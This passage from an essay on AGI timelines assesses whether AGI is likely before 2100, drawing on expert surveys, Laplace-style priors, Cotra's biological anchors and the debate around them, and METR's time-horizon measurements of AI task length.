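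The most systematic evidence for the skeptic is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, and the most common answer was 15 to 25 years away. Experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked the same as those of non-experts and the same as old predictions that had already failed. If people answer "about twenty years" whatever the date, their answers reflect a habit and carry no information about AI.

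One part of this finding, that experts do no better than anyone else, came from a spreadsheet error. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) identified the mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The resemblance between old and new predictions remains, but AI Impacts considers it only weak evidence that forecasters ignore new information.

Collections of public predictions also over-represent people with something exciting to announce. In the 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people as are known to have made public predictions before 1980. Most of those he surveyed seem to have thought, correctly, that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014.

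In the recent surveys, the forecast date for HLMI has moved closer instead of staying a fixed number of years away. The 50% date was 45 years away in the 2016 survey, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. Respondents may have overreacted to ChatGPT, but they were clearly revising their forecasts in response to events.

### Errors in the other direction

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who had argued the year before that AGI might arrive by 2030, checked how forecasts had fared over the previous 18 months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, though Todd thinks a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done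 pretty well.

The largest error was in mathematics. When AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who had predicted such rapid progress, and Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Superforecasters also underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July.

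Todd's title is a little too strong. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and some earlier forecasts of benchmark scores were good. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was about right on two benchmarks, fairly close on two others and 20 percentage points too low on a fifth. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, the forecasters expected 40% and AI reached 40.7%. Todd, looking a year further ahead, expected 32% on the same test by the end of 2026, but AI reached 94% by September.

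It is also a big step from benchmarks and revenue to AGI. Forecasters could predict progress too late in mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer, and still predict it too early in work where nobody can say exactly what a good answer is. Still, the recent record doesn't fit the claim that experts always overpromise. The predictions that proved too early came mostly from prominent individuals who volunteered them, while large groups polled over the past two years more often predicted progress too late.

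### What failed predictions can show

If the skeptic is right that AI forecasters are unreliable, we should trust their dates less, but it doesn't follow that AGI will arrive late. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years, but anyone who concluded from the missed deadline in 1968 that computers would never win was also wrong.

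A skeptic could reasonably answer that past forecasts tended to be too early, so we should push today's dates back. The 2023 survey put the 50% date for HLMI 24 years ahead, in 2047. Doubling the wait moves that date to 2071, and tripling it moves it to 2095. The wait would have to be more than about 3.2 times as long to move the median past 2100. Simon and Newell's chess forecast was off by a factor of 3.9, so an error that large is possible. But even if the median were about 2117, a good part of the probability would still fall within this century.

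Another approach ignores the forecasters and uses only the fact that people have tried and failed to build AGI since 1956, when the Dartmouth workshop founded the field. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the rule of succession for cases like this. It assumes that each year has the same unknown chance of success and that, before the first attempt, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n years of failure, the rule then gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) for failure in the next year.

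There have been 70 years of failure from 1956 to 2026, so the probability of failure next year is 71/72. If that happens, the probability for the year after is 72/73, and so on up to 144/145 for the 74th year, 2100. To find the chance that all 74 years fail, we multiply:

71/72 × 72/73 × 73/74 × … × 144/145 = 71/145

Everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels, which gives about a 49% chance of no AGI by 2100 and a 51% chance of AGI by then. So seventy years of failure, taken alone, can be compatible with even odds of AGI this century.

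This figure depends heavily on the prior, the probabilities we assume before looking at the evidence. Laplace's prior implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of being built in the first year, which nobody should believe. The starting date also matters. If we count from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, the same rule gives only a 17% chance of no AGI by 2100.

Tom Davidson tried to find a more sensible prior in *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Davidson looked at how often other ambitious research goals had succeeded and settled on a chance of roughly 1 in 300 for the first year. In general, if the first-year chance is 1/N, the probability of no success in the next m years, after n years of failure, is

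(N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's 71/145 as the probability of failure through 2100. Setting N to 300 gives 369/443, or 83%, which leaves a 17% chance that AGI arrives this century. A first-year chance of 1 in 100 raises that to 30%, and 1 in 1,000 lowers it to 6%. Davidson also tried measuring attempts by the amount of research or computation instead of by years. Both have been growing quickly, so each coming year would include more attempts than a year in the 1960s did. Davidson weighed several versions and reached a central estimate of about a 20% chance of AGI by 2100.

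Even this treatment, the most favorable to the skeptic's evidence, leaves roughly a one in five chance of AGI this century, compared with the panel's 80%. The method also leaves out almost everything people know about AI itself. Given the same number of years and the same effort, it would produce the same estimate even if the best program still played mediocre chess.

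## Do computing power and recent progress point to this century?

Computing power and the performance of current AI systems are more direct evidence about when AGI might arrive than the number of years people have been trying to build it. If training AGI takes a certain amount of computation, we can ask when developers will be able to afford that much. We can also look at how quickly AI is taking on harder and longer tasks.

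### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to use computing power to forecast when AGI will arrive in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI, or transformative AI, is roughly AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That isn't quite the definition of AGI, but people usually read Cotra's dates as dates for AGI.

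Cotra measures computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 of them. Cotra first asks how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the techniques of 2020. Nobody knows, so she uses the human brain, the one general intelligence we have, as a reference. She estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, but it is unclear what should count as "training" a brain, so she considers several answers.

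One way to estimate the computation needed to train a transformative model is to count what a human brain does before a person reaches peak productivity. That takes about a billion seconds (32 years), and at 10^15 FLOP per second the total is 10^24 FLOP. Cotra thinks this is much too low, because GPT-3 was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text, and if 10^24 FLOP were enough, some company would probably have built a transformative model already. After adjusting for this, she gets a median of 10^28 FLOP.

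At the other extreme, the training might be all of evolution since the first neurons appeared, about 10^16 seconds ago. Cotra assumes that around 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's, which performs perhaps 10^4 FLOP per second. That makes 10^25 FLOP per second in total, and 10^41 FLOP over the whole period.

The answers she trusts most start from a neural network about as powerful as a brain:

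training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the network performs per second of experience, which Cotra sets at 10^16. P is the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. K and α are constants that determine how many examples a network of that size needs. H is the "horizon", the seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change made the network better or worse. This might take a sentence or two for a customer-service program, but months for a program that plans research. Cotra calls H her biggest source of uncertainty and tries short, medium and long horizons. The last anchor, the genome, combines a long horizon with only as many parameters as human DNA has bytes.

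Cotra's medians are below, with the weight she gives each anchor, according to Epoch AI's summary of the method.

| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 15% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
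| More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

Cotra then projected what developers could afford. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen about a millionfold. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Together, these assumptions determine the growth of "effective compute", which is training computation multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms.

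Finally, she estimated the chance that, by a given year, the affordable amount of computing power would exceed the required amount. The chance was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052.

Much of the room for a skeptic to disagree is in the last row of the table. Cotra gives that row 10%, and she could see someone defending 25%, but not 50%. One of her reasons is that evolution looks very wasteful. The game-playing program AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP to train, less than all those worms perform in one second.

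### How the forecast has held up

Six years later, Cotra's date looks too late to most people who follow the subject. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) traces the error mainly to an underestimate of growth in effective compute. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published an updated version of the model in 2023, expected it to grow about 3.6 times a year. It grew about 10.7 times a year, because physical computation grew 3.6 times and algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year. Their forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, but they expected algorithmic efficiency to grow only about 1.3 times a year.

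Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mostly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She suspected that progress toward a transformative model would be slower, so she lowered the estimate. She also warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like image recognition. When John Crox reran Davidson's version of the model with the measured growth rates, it gave 2030.

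A simplified calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. Suppose that effective compute starts at 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and grows by the same factor g every year. The number of years needed to reach 10^35, close to Cotra's medium-horizon estimate, is

(35 − 23) / log₁₀(g)

At 3.6 times a year this is 12/0.556, or about 22 years. The table repeats the calculation for the evolution anchor, using the 10^41 in Cotra's own report. (Alexander gives 10^45, but Cotra's arithmetic doesn't lead there.)

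| FLOP needed | At 3.6 times a year | At 10.7 times a year | Misses 2100 if growth averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^35 | about 22 years (2042) | about 12 years (2032) | below 1.4 times a year |
| 10^41 | about 32 years (2052) | about 17 years (2037) | below 1.7 times a year |

Constant growth is unrealistic. Cotra's median is later than 2042 partly because she expected growth to slow, and it surely will, since no company can keep multiplying its spending forever. But the slowdown would have to be severe for the objection to hold. If effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year from 2020 to 2026, it is now about 10^29. To stay below 10^35 until 2100, it would have to grow by a factor of less than about 1.2 a year on average. Algorithmic progress alone would exceed that rate if it continued at even Cotra's cautious pace, although she assumed it would eventually hit a limit, and nobody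 knows where that limit is.

Growth could also speed up if AI helps with the research. Davidson's version included this effect, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a heavily redacted study claiming that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

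### Do brains tell us anything about AGI?

This assumes that the anchors are roughly the right size, which Eliezer Yudkowsky denies. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is a dialogue that begins with Hans Moravec, whose 1988 forecast used a similar method and failed. Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010. They reached it in 2008, but AGI did not arrive.

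Yudkowsky argues that when AGI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes at that level of knowledge. He thinks we can extrapolate only the first, and that AGI will use computation so differently from brains or evolution that comparisons with them are worthless. He is also suspicious of a 2020 report's estimate of 2050, because forecasters have an old joke that strong AI is always thirty years away.

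*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* defends the report as a rough upper limit on when AGI will arrive. Once developers can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, somebody will do that or find a cheaper way, so a new approach to AI would make AGI arrive sooner. Yudkowsky himself says that knowledge mostly accumulates, so the cheapest method known today will probably look expensive later. His objection is a good reason to distrust the 2052 estimate, but it doesn't support expecting AGI as late as 2300.

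A skeptic can point out that the upper limit holds only if the brute-force method works at all. Yudkowsky suspected that it wouldn't, and he expected a scaled-up GPT to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. So far this looks wrong. Alexander finds that returns to computation have stayed mostly predictable, with one notable change around 2024, when developers began letting models do much more computation before answering. That change made progress faster, though it is debatable whether it counts as the kind of new idea Yudkowsky had in mind.

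The blogger Nostalgebraist objects instead that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restates the assumption that Moore's Law, the long decline in the price of computation, will continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper, developers will obviously be able to afford any amount of it eventually, even enough to rerun evolution. Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor will hit the Earth, and that working out a date from them is still useful.

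The reply is a little hasty, because a stall in chip progress is much more likely than a meteor strike. But Cotra did not assume that prices would fall forever, and recent growth has also depended heavily on spending and algorithms. An early hardware stall could help push AGI past 2100, but only if spending and algorithmic progress also slowed a great deal. Nostalgebraist noticed the weak point in the forecast, which was that its estimate of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper. Correcting this made the predicted date for AGI earlier.

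### Progress up to late 2026

Forecasts based on computation mean little unless the extra computation is producing more capable systems. The clearest evidence that it is comes from mathematics. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best AI scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

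AI has also solved problems that nobody had solved. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example is very quick to check but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, appeared in November and was also made with AI.

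These results may be weaker evidence about AGI than they seem. Computers can often check answers in mathematics, so a model can train on huge numbers of problems without people to grade its answers.

METR tries to measure something closer to ordinary work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model is predicted to complete with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. They estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

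The pace has since increased. METR published its latest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Going from 110 minutes to 40 hours takes about four and a half doublings. The releases of o3 and Astra were about 17 months apart, which gives a little under four months per doubling. That is roughly consistent with the reported rate, even though METR changed its set of tasks in between.

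### How far to trust the time horizons

The exact horizons are uncertain. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. In METR (2026), a post about METR's modeling assumptions, correcting one statistical mistake lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

The human times are another weak spot. According to *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, METR's human testers had little incentive to do their best. The absurd figure in the title comes from comparing Claude Opus 4.5 directly with those testers. If better-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the same kind of analysis gives the model a horizon of only 36 minutes. Nathan Witkin has also criticized METR's human baselines.

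Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis object to the measure itself, arguing that the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian 2026) gives this some support. Using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, and some of the earlier growth in horizons was easier to achieve than the chart suggests. But the models of 2026 are well past that range.

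The estimated growth rate is more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. METR may have used stronger testers on the harder tasks, and this possible bias remains untested.

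Suppose METR's number is ten times too high and the best models can handle only four-hour tasks. At one doubling every 3.6 months, they would make up the difference in a year. These criticisms are good reasons to doubt that AGI is two years away, but such an error cannot delay it by 74 years unless the growth stops.

### Judgment, robots and trends without causes

A stronger criticism is that the tasks leave out much of what makes work difficult. METR acknowledged in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that all its tasks came from software engineering and research. The 2026 update added work that calls for judgment, and the models did badly. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the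 poor results on open-ended tasks were unsurprising, as Newsroom America reports.

A plausible explanation is that developers have made much of their recent progress through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This works well when a computer can check the answer within seconds, but much less well for choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define and may take years to show. This weakness is the best current evidence against AGI in the next few years. It would count against AGI this century only if nobody could find another way to teach models judgment. People learn judgment from feedback that is just as slow and vague.

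Yann LeCun makes a broader argument from robots. A teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours of practice, and a ten-year-old can clear a dinner table without special training, but no robot learns such things so easily. In talks, LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old's brain has received roughly 10^14 bytes through the eyes, at about two megabytes per second over about 16,000 waking hours. A large language model is trained on about the same amount of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

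LeCun concludes that text contains too little information to teach a machine how the world works. Text is also easier to predict than video. A model can give a probability to every possible next word, but not to every possible next moment of a video, because video is continuous and full of unpredictable detail.

If LeCun is right, AGI may require a different kind of system, like the one he is already trying to build. That could take many years, but the argument gives no reason to think it would take until 2100. The lack of capable household robots also matters less if AGI is defined by intellectual work alone.

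The most general objection is that a trend proves nothing about the future unless we know what causes it. If METR's trend continues, AI will be completing year-long tasks, about 2,000 hours of work, sometime in 2028. But the chart doesn't show why the trend should last until then, and growth that is about to level off can look exponential until shortly before it does. A trend can also continue as predicted without producing AGI, as Moravec's hardware trend did.

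We know some of the causes of recent progress, including more computation, better algorithms and reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. These make it reasonable to expect more progress in programming and mathematics, though it might slow if money runs short or if too little of the remaining work can be checked. The objection is therefore right that the chart can't give a date for AGI. But the fact that the trend may stop doesn't show that AGI won't arrive before 2100. A skeptic who claims this has to predict that progress will stop short of AGI and not resume for more than seventy years, and has to explain what would cause that.
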